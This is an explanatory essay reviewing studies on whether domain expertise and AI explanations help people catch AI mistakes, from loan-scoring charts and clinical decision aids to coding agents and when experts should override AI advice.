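An explanation gives only the AI's reasons for its answer, whereas domain knowledge can give a person independent grounds for judging whether the answer is true. Explaining the AI is easy to confuse with teaching the subject because both add material to the screen and may mention the same facts. Researchers who want people to catch an AI's mistakes have more often tried to explain the AI than to teach the subject.

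An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the AI to its answer. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, just as a person can honestly report the bad reasons for a bad decision.

### One loan application

Suppose an engineer applies for a three-year loan. Her application lists an income of $95,000 and a contract on an offshore wind farm that ends in four months. The AI puts her chance of repaying at 88%, compared with an average of 70% for all applicants, and recommends the loan. A feature-importance chart divides the 18-point difference among the facts that the AI used:

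| Fact | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Income of $95,000 | +12 points |
| No late payments in two years | +8 points |
| Small loan compared with income | +5 points |
| Existing debts | −7 points |

SHAP, one of the most popular methods of explaining AI predictions, produces charts like this. Even if this one perfectly reflects how the AI made its prediction, the loan may be a bad idea, because the income could stop long before the repayments do. To notice this, an investor has to know that income helps only if it lasts as long as the loan, and that contractors can go months between jobs. An investor who knows neither will probably find the chart reassuring, since people with high incomes usually repay.

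A chart of what influenced the AI has no bar for the end of the contract, because the AI did not use it. The chart can't list what should have influenced the AI, so omissions are especially hard to spot. Strange reasons can also lead to right answers. An AI might mark an applicant down for applying at three in the morning, which a loan officer could find absurd even if such applicants do default more often.

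### The argument from checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. On this view, an accurate account of the AI's reasoning is not enough. Fok and Weld add that for most decisions, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for many disappointing results.

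A little probability makes the argument more exact. Let r be the share of the AI's right answers for which a person finds the explanation convincing, and m the same share for its mistaken answers. Then, after a convincing explanation,

odds that the AI is right = usual odds that it is right × (r ÷ m)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. Suppose an expert finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but only 45% of those for wrong answers. A convincing explanation then raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. An unconvincing one lowers the chance that the AI is right to about 42%, which justifies overruling it on a yes-or-no question. A novice who finds 90% of both kinds convincing learns nothing from the explanation about whether the answer is right, and should still put the chance at 80%. If the explanation makes the novice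 more willing to follow the AI anyway, it has lowered their threshold for accepting answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who can judge an explanation may know enough to judge the case without it, and those who can't judge the case may not be able to judge the explanation either. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people in between, who might not find an error by themselves but would recognise it if they looked in the right place.

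### Explanations that mainly persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three tasks, including judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law-school admission test. It used an AI about as accurate as the participants so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The AI's help improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, much as written reasons did in the tutoring experiment.

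Those explanations may have been too hard to check. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tried to make checking easy. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the others. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, it might count a final grade heavily against an applicant whose CV showed that the grade was above average.

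Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not, even though comparing the chart with the CV should have exposed the error. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate. They also raised participants' average rating of their own understanding of the AI from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

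However, the effect on reliance was small (r = −0.17 between seeing the charts and departing from the inaccurate scores). Checking also didn't give a definite answer, because people can reasonably disagree about how much a good grade should count. About 40% of the participants said they had experience as recruiters, and this made no significant difference to the results. But this comparison was exploratory, and reported experience is a weak measure of recruiting skill.

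Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at why explanations might persuade people. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. The researchers altered the AI's input so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how features of the car had affected the prediction. Participants who considered the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from right answers to wrong ones. Overall, perceived transparency had almost the same association with switching to right answers (0.174) as with switching to wrong ones (0.173).

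The study provides much weaker evidence about explanations. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned people to see explanations, but they measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of 200.

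### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they might gain by checking. Across five experiments, a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much less work than solving the maze.

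Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall, even if they could not have found the route themselves. This requires no domain knowledge beyond the rules of mazes. Loan approval has no equivalent test, because nobody can tell from the application whether the borrower will repay.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with professionals that come closer to ordinary work. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both groups averaged more than 13 years of experience. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a random half also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of each picture that most influenced the score.

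| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Threshold | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on pictures with a problem and on pictures without one. The last two rows are separate calculations based on the group averages. They suggest that heatmaps made the factory workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones and hardly changed their overall willingness to follow the AI. For the radiologists, heatmaps mostly increased that willingness. They followed more right predictions but also more wrong ones, so the paper's general conclusion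 that heatmaps help experts overrule the AI's errors applies only to the factory.

The radiologists improved overall with heatmaps because they raised fewer false alarms. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps. The balanced accuracy figures imply that heatmaps raised the share of lesion-free X-rays they correctly cleared from about 68% to 77%, while the AI alone cleared about 93%. The radiologists could therefore have improved on lesion-free X-rays by following the AI more often, even if the heatmaps taught them nothing about its errors.

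A missing component is easier to confirm than a faint shadow on a lung. Once a heatmap points to the right part of a circuit board, the worker can compare that part with the picture of a faultless board that the interface provided. A radiologist may look where the heatmap points and still be unsure. Both experiments provide little evidence about errors, though, because the AI was wrong on only five circuit boards and five X-rays, judging by its reported accuracy.

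Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to non-experts recruited online, who gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did. Their balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers, and the share of defects they found rose by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. This counts against the idea that explanations help only people with domain expertise. But the picture of a faultless board also supplies domain knowledge, since it shows what a good board looks like whatever the AI predicts. If the non-experts had it too, they could check many of the highlighted areas without any experience of electronics.

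These results support a strong argument for explanations. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each picture, with or without heatmaps, and nobody can examine every part of a circuit board in that time. An explanation can direct a person's attention and knowledge to the part the answer depends on. In the loan example, an experienced investor who sees the large bar for income might look again at the engineer's job and notice when the contract ends.

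### When expertise and explanations vary together

If explanations help people in proportion to what they can check, experts should judge explanations more accurately than novices. Ford and Keane's handwriting experiment gives some evidence of this. Participants saw each of the AI's readings alongside the three training examples that had most influenced it, and rated how helpful the examples were. For the familiar Arabic numerals, the average rating was 4.77 out of 5 when the AI was right and 3.49 when it was wrong. For the Kannada numerals, which participants could not read, the averages were 4.37 and 3.71, a gap about half as large.

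Every participant saw the examples, so the experiment can't show whether they helped anyone spot errors. Ford and Keane describe an earlier study, using only Arabic numerals, in which some people saw no examples. Those who saw examples still recognised the AI's errors but judged them to be less wrong. Explanations can therefore make people judge a mistake less harshly, even on a subject they have known since childhood.

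Doctors do not always recognise a bad explanation either. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The doctors saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI and was right 70% of the time, followed by a written explanation. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not entirely relevant. The doctors rated the wrong explanations about as clear, appropriate and useful as the right ones, so r and m in the formula above were nearly equal.

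The residents rated the explanations more highly than the specialists did, and only the residents' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment. That increase may have been reasonable, because the AI was more accurate than the average participant. The study cannot show how much of the increase was due to the explanations, since everyone saw both the diagnoses and the explanations. Cabitza and colleagues do not report whether specialists were better than residents at telling right explanations from wrong ones, the comparison that would best test the argument from checking. Half of the wrong explanations accompanied difficult ECGs, where even a specialist might have been unsure, and none accompanied the simple ones.

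An explanation can be wrong when the AI's answer is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They had 136 people with different levels of expertise identify birds, and found that incorrect explanations and expertise both affected how participants relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. For example, a birdwatcher who sees the right species name next to a description of the wrong wing markings might rightly doubt the explanation but then also reject the correct name, while someone who can't tell that the markings are wrong would not have that reason to reject it.

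Expertise may also affect which explanations are useful. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes work by Wang and Yin on predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Showing people with some domain expertise how much each fact contributed to the prediction could help them understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and calibrate their trust. In Bayer and colleagues' chess study, explanations increased trust only among stronger players.

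### Showing what would have changed the AI's answer

In their own experiment, Cau and Spano asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI assistance. Others saw the AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applications, the contribution of each fact, a rule, or counterfactuals. A counterfactual shows how an application would have to differ for the AI to give a different answer. In the engineer's case, it might show that the AI would have recommended rejection if her income had been $50,000.

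Neither charts of each fact's contribution nor counterfactuals significantly improved overall accuracy by the study's standard. In exploratory analyses, however, if the coefficients have their usual meaning, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. That would mean counterfactuals helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, which most explanations in these studies have not done.

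A counterfactual may help because it gives people something specific to question. Anyone who learns that the engineer's loan depends on her income can ask whether the income will last, even if they know little about lending. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and each person saw only eight loans, so the pattern needs a separate test. Participants also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the charts. In the recruitment study, charts made people feel that they understood more while bringing them closer to wrong scores. Together, these results suggest that asking people which explanation they find clearest is a poor way to choose one.

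### Domain knowledge inside an explanation

Some participants who saw how much each fact contributed complained that they could not tell why the AI had weighted the facts that way, which is partly a question about lending. Designers can try to answer it by including domain knowledge in the explanation, as in one version of Dikmen's lending assistant.

In the ECG study, one explanation supported a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by pointing to uneven heartbeats and the absence of P waves, the small bumps that normally come before each beat. This explanation combines features visible on the ECG with the medical fact that P waves disappear in atrial fibrillation. A doctor can check both without relying on the AI.

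An explanation like this could help someone who has neither the knowledge to judge a case nor the time to acquire it. It can also mislead people without saying anything false. An assistant recommending the engineer's loan could add that high incomes help borrowers cope with unexpected bills. This is true and makes the recommendation more convincing, but it omits the equally relevant fact that her income may soon stop. When a system chooses which domain knowledge to show based on its answer, people can no longer use that knowledge as an independent check. Showing the same guidance on income whatever the AI recommended would avoid this problem.

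Experiments that use human-written explanations may also overestimate what an AI could provide. The cardiologist knew which features of an ECG matter to a doctor, and the entomologist who marked the insect photographs knew which features of the insects matter. Senoner and colleagues object to using experts' annotations in place of a real system's explanations because the results cannot show whether the system's own explanations would help.

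### What an explanation can teach people about themselves

Explanations may help even people who never check individual answers. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which includes judging how likely one is to be right. For each case, participants chose whether to make a prediction themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing what the AI would predict. A randomly selected half first saw charts of how the AI generally weighed each factor.

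In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the actual asking price.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions agents expected to make | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Correct predictions they made | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Cases left to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error over all cases | €335,426 | €183,929 |

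The charts made the agents less overconfident, and the agents left more cases to the AI. The rise in their own accuracy was not significant, and they seem to have learned little about apartment prices. For one apartment, each agent had to choose whether to use the AI before seeing any details, so no one could keep the case just because it looked easy. Among the agents who kept it, those who had seen the charts predicted the price no better than those who had not. The benefit came mostly from agents leaving the AI the cases they would have got badly wrong. Even so, the average error would have been only €113,524 if the AI had made every prediction.

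The second experiment used 30 peer-to-peer loans and 152 people who worked in finance or insurance. The charts reduced their average overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points and raised the accuracy of their final predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%. The charts also made participants slightly better at recognising which loans they would find difficult, widening the gap in confidence between easier and harder loans from 2.3 to 5.2 points. Confidence was still a poor guide to which loans to hand over, because the gap in accuracy was much larger. In an earlier test without AI, people had been right about 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones.

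The effect on confidence appeared mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. The paper's example is a loan officer who learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She now wonders whether she judges new clients as well as she had assumed. An explanation can have this effect only on someone who already has views about the subject. But the researchers did not control who agreed with the AI and asked about agreement after showing the charts, so other differences between these people could also explain the result.

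Becoming less confident helped these participants because they had started out overconfident and the AI predicted apartment prices much better than the agents did. It could do harm if the AI had learned a misleading pattern. For example, a loan officer who was right to ignore whether applicants were new might begin to doubt herself and leave the AI the cases she would have judged better.

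## Does expertise still help when an AI agent does the whole task?

Most experiments so far asked people to accept or reject one AI answer at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and describing the results. The person who receives the finished work then has to decide what to check. Physicians who received faulty diagnoses from ChatGPT could compare each one with a short written case, but an agent's mistake may be in one line of a long program and leave the final report looking normal.

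How many mistakes a person catches depends on where they look as well as on what they know:

share of errors caught = share located in the parts they inspect × share of those they recognise

Expertise can help people catch an agent's errors only in the parts of the work they inspect. An expert who can recognise 90% of the errors but inspects only the parts that contain 20% of them would catch 18% of the total. A novice who reads everything but recognises only 10% of the errors would catch 10%. Expertise may also help people choose which parts to inspect.

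People find it hard to check what an agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes studies in which people missed small but important errors in an agent's long record of its work. They could also rely on the agent too much when its overall process looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate.

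### How an agent built a meaningless model

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by Qianou Ma and colleagues, looks most closely at what expertise does when an agent does the whole task. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their company. They used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test that gave data scientists several days and no AI.

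The data described people's working patterns, such as their hours in meetings and on email, but did not record who had left. The instructions pointed this out and asked participants to find a way round it. When the researchers tried simply giving the agent the instructions, it made an error known as label leakage. A label is what a model learns to predict, in this case whether someone left. The error can arise like this:

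1. The agent makes up a rule for who left. For example, it might label people as leavers if they often work late and attend few meetings.
2. It trains a model to predict this label from data that includes late work and meetings.
3. It tests the model on other employees. Their labels come from the same rule, so the model gets 90% or more of them right.

The high accuracy shows only that the model learned the made-up rule. If the agent had instead labelled people who rarely work late as leavers, the model could have scored just as well. The results contain no information about whether people who work late really quit.

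Suppose the agent combines late work and meetings into a risk score and uses the score to create the label. The obvious fix of removing the score from the model's inputs doesn't work, because the model can still reconstruct the score from the figures that went into it. Taking the label from later weeks than the inputs is sounder, because the model then has to make a real prediction. Even then, only records of actual departures could show whether it predicts attrition.

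### Experts understood more but finished less

The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated data-science experience. All five data scientists counted as experts, along with two product managers and a software engineer. After the task, the researchers tested how well participants understood what they had built. They also graded each notebook, the document containing the code and results, for completeness and for validity, meaning how soundly it dealt with the missing label, the model and the testing.

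| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Noticed the circularity | 2 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Produced a full working model with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Trained models that had label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts understood much more on average, but three of the eight scored zero. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist, who told the researchers "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," handed the task to three subagents, which are agents that the main one starts. He did not look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result.

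Inspecting the agent's work without the relevant knowledge did not help much either. Two designers read through the work at length, one of them trying to go line by line, but each of their notebooks scored only 38% for validity. One designer said she did not understand the work and could not really pick out problems, but would keep reading.

Some novices asked the agent to check its own work. One had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks with label leakage. The researchers used a language model to help with grading, and they had to correct its scores because it sometimes missed the leakage too.

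Participants who understood their work tended to finish less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. Two designers completed the whole notebook but scored zero for understanding, while a data scientist answered every question correctly but completed only an eighth of the notebook. The 30-minute limit probably made this trade-off stronger than it would be in ordinary work, where an expert could continue the next day.

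The experts' better understanding had less effect on their work. Their notebooks were about 15 percentage points less complete than the novices', and most of the models they trained were still circular. A manager is less likely to act on an unfinished notebook than on a finished one with a meaningless 90% accuracy, so the unfinished one may do less harm. But four experts produced models with the same flaw as the novices' and did not notice it.

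The sample is also too small to settle how much expertise helps. A rough test suggests that a gap this large in understanding scores would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two people who noticed the circularity would both be in the expert group by chance about 15% of the time. Both were data scientists, which fits the idea that training matters, but participants rated their own expertise, and the study covered only one firm, one agent and one task.

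People also missed mistakes other than label leakage. The same participants later reviewed, without AI, a plan and a notebook that each contained planted errors. More than half noticed most of the errors visible in the text. But nobody noticed that the notebook explained the meaning of a negative correlation when the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. To catch this, they would have had to compare the explanation with the numbers.

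### Experts who trusted the agent

In this study of 20 people, those with higher expertise scores were more willing to trust and delegate to an agent (r = 0.51), whereas experts in many earlier studies were warier of AI than novices. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. How often people used AI made up a quarter of the expertise score, which may have inflated the correlation.

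Participants' trust in the agent did not reliably predict how they used it. The four who steered the agent closely and challenged its work were all experts who trusted it. The only sceptical expert pasted in the instructions, delegated the work and reviewed it superficially. Participants who expressed more trust before the task were more confident in their notebooks afterwards (ρ = 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

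Some participants described themselves as more or less involved in work with agents than they were during the task. Seven of the twelve novices overstated their involvement and none understated it. Three experts overstated theirs and five understated it. Participants had been describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference.

A person's confidence in AI for a particular task may matter more than their general trust in it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people to give examples of using generative AI at work and to say whether they had thought critically each time. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of 936 examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (β = −0.69).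 Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds (β = 0.26). General trust in AI had no detectable effect once the analysis included these ratings.

This pattern would make sense if people who know a subject check the AI more. Some participants said they couldn't tell whether an answer was right because they didn't know enough about the topic. But Lee and colleagues measured self-confidence rather than knowledge, and had participants report their own critical thinking. The survey cannot show whether that thinking caught any errors. The link with confidence in the AI could also run the other way, since people who check an AI carefully may find mistakes and become less confident in it.

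### Do experienced programmers find more errors?

Several studies from 2026 compare how experienced and less experienced programmers review AI-written code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software developers, and watched 14 developers at work. About half of respondents with eight or more years' experience said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with about 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years. People who read more carefully also reported accepting fewer pieces of code that later turned out to have a bug (ρ = −0.53).

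The real gap in reading habits could be wider if novices overstate how closely they check, as the attrition study suggests. But reading more did not guarantee understanding. During the observed sessions, the researchers asked developers to explain, fix or change part of what they had built. Their understanding depended on whether they had written the code themselves or the agent had followed their team's conventions, rather than on seniority.

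Experienced developers may also make the agent's work easier to inspect by keeping its changes small. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with software engineers, found that juniors and seniors controlled agents differently. According to Latif and colleagues' summary, juniors accepted code that passed superficial checks, while seniors preferred small changes they could test and verify by hand.

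Experience may not help people recognise an error even when they look directly at it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, short checks that make a program report an error if its result breaks a rule. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

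One function in the experiment returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it would have rejected some correct results, but only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error. The researchers found no evidence that programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy. However, most participants had ten years' experience or less, so the experiment provides little evidence about the veterans who reported reading most carefully in the Bangladeshi survey.

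Many programmers check AI-written code mainly by running it. In the Bangladeshi survey, 73% ran the code and looked at the output. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that over half of the scientists it surveyed also ran the code. Running it would not expose label leakage, because a circular model runs without errors and has excellent measured accuracy. The scientists' methods of checking varied little with experience, but their confidence did change. Less experienced scientists were more confident in the AI than in themselves, and this reversed at about four years of programming.

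### Preventing errors before the agent makes them

In a typical experiment on AI advice, everyone receives equally good advice. But an agent's work depends partly on what the person asks for, so expertise can prevent errors as well as catch them. In the attrition task, someone could have prevented the leakage by telling the agent, before it wrote any code, to take the label from later weeks than the inputs.

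Let q be the chance that the agent's work is right, given the person's instructions, and k the share of faulty work that the person notices and fixes. If they don't spoil work that was already right, then

chance that the final work is right = q + (1 − q) × k

Suppose a person gives an agent vague instructions, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the person fixes half of its failures. The final work is then right 85% of the time. Someone whose precise instructions raise the agent's success rate to 90% does better without checking anything.

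Usage data suggest that people with more expertise get more out of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The more domain expertise a person had, the more work the agent did for each instruction. According to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work, novices reached verified success in about 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or expert knowledge. Most of the gain therefore came between the novice and intermediate levels.

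The expertise ratings came from the sessions themselves, based on how precise a person's instructions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The ratings therefore measure knowledge of the task rather than seniority. But a session that went well may have made the user look more expert, so the figures probably overstate how much expertise contributes to success.

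More experienced developers also seem to accept agents' work more readily. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Schulz's summary of the study for Cursor, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, reports that acceptance of the agent's code rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience. One standard deviation was 6.6 years, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Less experienced developers, however, accepted more suggestions from autocomplete, which proposes code as people type.

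Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give agents better instructions, choose better-defined tasks or feel more confident about judging the code. Better instructions and better-defined tasks would make more of the code worth accepting. Confidence alone could just make developers readier to accept it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often the code each group accepted was wrong.

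## When should an expert follow the AI, and what helps?

An expert who is harder to persuade than a novice will avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also reject some of its right answers. Which effect matters more depends largely on how often the AI is right. For decisions with two options, a short calculation gives the point at which the two effects cancel out.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose experts follow wrong advice less often than novices by Δw, and right advice less often by Δc. If the AI's accuracy is p, the accuracy formula from the first section gives

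experts' accuracy − novices' accuracy = (1 − p) × Δw − p × Δc

The first term is what the experts gain from their caution when the AI is wrong, and the second is what they lose by it when the AI is right. The two cancel out when

p = Δw ÷ (Δw + Δc)

The experts' caution helps only when the AI's accuracy is below this break-even point. The two hypothetical people in the first section differed by 40 percentage points when the advice was wrong and 15 when it was right, so they would do equally well with an AI that was right about 73% of the time.

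In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, when participants saw only the AI's label, the trained tutors followed wrong labels 9.5 percentage points less often than the non-tutors, and right labels 7.2 percentage points less often. The break-even accuracy is therefore 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.072), or about 57%. The AI was right 80% of the time, so the tutors' extra caution led to about four fewer correct decisions in every 100. The same calculation for the three displays that added explanations gives break-even points between 53% and 61%.

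Those figures agree partly because the same people used all the displays. The tutors' disadvantage with the label alone was not statistically significant, so the data do not rule out a break-even point as high as 80%.

The calculation also assumes that people would treat a worse AI as they treated this one. The experiment can't test that, because the AI's accuracy never varied. The researchers also made its first five labels correct so that early errors wouldn't put people off. If the AI had been right only 57% of the time, both groups might have grown more suspicious, and the tutors might have adjusted more, as the entomology students did when they noticed wrong insect labels. That would move the break-even point, which depends on the gaps between the two groups.

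Counting decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad. If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, then

break-even accuracy = k × Δw ÷ (k × Δw + Δc)

With the tutors' figures, the break-even point reaches 80% when k is about 3. It would be 93% when k is 10, the ratio between a bad loan and a missed good one in the earlier lending example. A cautious expert can therefore make more mistakes than a novice and still do less harm. For example, a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's all-clear may order an unnecessary scan, while one who wrongly accepts it may miss a cancer.

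### What happens as the AI improves

The same caution loses more correct decisions when the AI is more accurate. Caution increases the number of correct decisions only if Δw is more than p ÷ (1 − p) times as large as Δc, where p is the probability that the AI is right. This threshold is 4 for an 80%-accurate AI and 19 for a 95%-accurate one. For the tutors, Δw was only about 1.3 times Δc. If nobody's habits changed, the tutors would make about six fewer correct decisions per 100 than the non-tutors with a 95%-accurate AI, instead of four fewer.

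According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation has found that people rely more on an aid when it is more reliable, but by less than its reliability warrants. Their performance therefore falls further short of the best possible as the aid improves.

Relying more on an AI can also mean accepting more of its errors. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles, and its advice was right on 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others. Among people who could see how the program had calculated its scores, those with the less reliable version rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more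 reliable version rejected 65%. Reliability made no clear difference among people with a simpler display, and the effect across both displays was not significant. The experiment is only weak evidence that a more reliable AI makes people less vigilant.

Lower vigilance is not always a mistake either. Someone who follows half the wrong advice of an 80%-accurate AI accepts 10 errors in every 100 decisions. If the AI improves to 95% and the person follows 80% of its wrong advice, they accept only 4.

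The remaining errors may still be harder to find. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in people labelling images, who also raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Checking an AI's advice is a different task, but if the effect carries over, an expert who seldom sees an error will need stronger evidence before flagging one.

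As an AI improves, its remaining errors may also be subtler and therefore harder for experts to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the wrong ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which concludes that employers find it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that the volume of work can grow faster than accuracy improves. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

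### When an override is worth making

The break-even point compares experts with novices. An organisation may care more about how an expert compares with the AI alone, since it could accept all of the AI's advice. Each time a person overrides the AI on a two-option decision, they either correct a mistake or introduce one, so they improve on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are right.

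The tutors fell far short of this standard. On 100 decisions, they would reject about seven wrong labels and 16 or 17 right ones, so only 29% of their overrides would be right. With the same habits, they would beat an AI only if it was right less than about 62% of the time. The non-tutors' overrides were hardly any better, and both groups would have scored higher by accepting every label.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tests this condition on data from seven clinical tasks. In each task, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. The last column below comes from the paper's counts of cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

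| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
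| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half the overrides were right, and the clinicians would have done better to follow the AI every time. In the other three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either alone.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians overrode the AI too often in the four failures. Clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They gave up only 9% to 15% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when it was right. Campagner and colleagues describe the opposite problem, calling the failures a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

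If the AI is more accurate than the expert on a two-option task, it must also be right in most of their disagreements. This suggests a rough rule. An expert who knows they are less accurate than the AI should follow it unless they have a specific reason to think it has made a mistake on this case, such as a relevant fact that it did not use. An expert who knows they are more accurate should keep their own answer unless they have a specific reason to doubt it.

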